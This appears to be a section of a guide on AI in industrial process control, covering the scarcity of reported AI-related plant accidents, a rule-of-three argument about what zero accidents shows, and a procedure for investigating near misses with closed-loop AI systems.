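Very few failures of AI in live process control are public, and no published accident investigation appears to attribute an accident to one. Wen and colleagues studied the 30 most recent final accident reports from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), issued between September 2017 and May 2025, and none involved AI.

RISI, an online database of industrial security incidents last updated in January 2015, lists relevant older precedents, including a worm on advanced process control servers in France in 2003, a hacker who changed a Canadian chemical plant's setpoints by modem in 2002, and wrong code that shut down a British food plant in 1997. More recent AI cases are different. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes a laboratory exercise, and the attackers at Monterrey used AI from outside.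 Computertrends' *Chybující AI* reports a Gartner analyst's prediction that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028.

The lack of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety. Few plants run AI in closed loop, the CSB covers only serious accidents in the United States, and companies seldom publish a spoiled batch or a needless shutdown. Suppose 20 plants had each run such systems for two years and would have published every accident. By the rule of three, no accidents in those 40 plant-years would still be consistent with a rate as high as one every 13 years at each plant.

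### Learning from incidents

With so few lessons available from elsewhere, a company has to learn from its own near misses. It should investigate any unexplained fallback or hurried operator takeover, even if the column stayed within its limits.

The shift team should first save the program's inputs, outputs, version and limits, together with the alarms and the operators' actions, before the historian compresses them. Engineers then replay the event with the same version to see whether the command recurs. If it does, they can change one input at a time to find what produced it. If it does not, the cause may be timing, the network or, with a language model, randomness in its answers. Operators should give their account before they see the replay, because hindsight alters what people remember noticing.

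An incident investigation that ends at "the model gave a wrong output" is as incomplete as one that ends at "the engineer opened the wrong valve". The CSB looked beyond the engineer's error in its report on a furnace explosion at Shell's Monaca plant in Pennsylvania in June 2025. According to Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion*, two valves were mistakenly open together, which let flammable gas flow back into a lit furnace. The CSB found that the screen showed three nearly identical valves, that the engineer had never done the task before, and that Shell relied on 11 procedural controls although an engineered safeguard was available. It recommended an engineered control that would prevent the backflow in every operating mode.

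After an incident with the level program, investigators should find out why the limits allowed the command, why no check caught it, and what the operator could see. Their work should lead to a change in the plant, the program or the drills, and to a new test that reproduces the incident and that every later version must pass. The company should then tell the supplier and warn other sites that run the same version. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, so a company willing to publish one there can also help plants it has no connection with.
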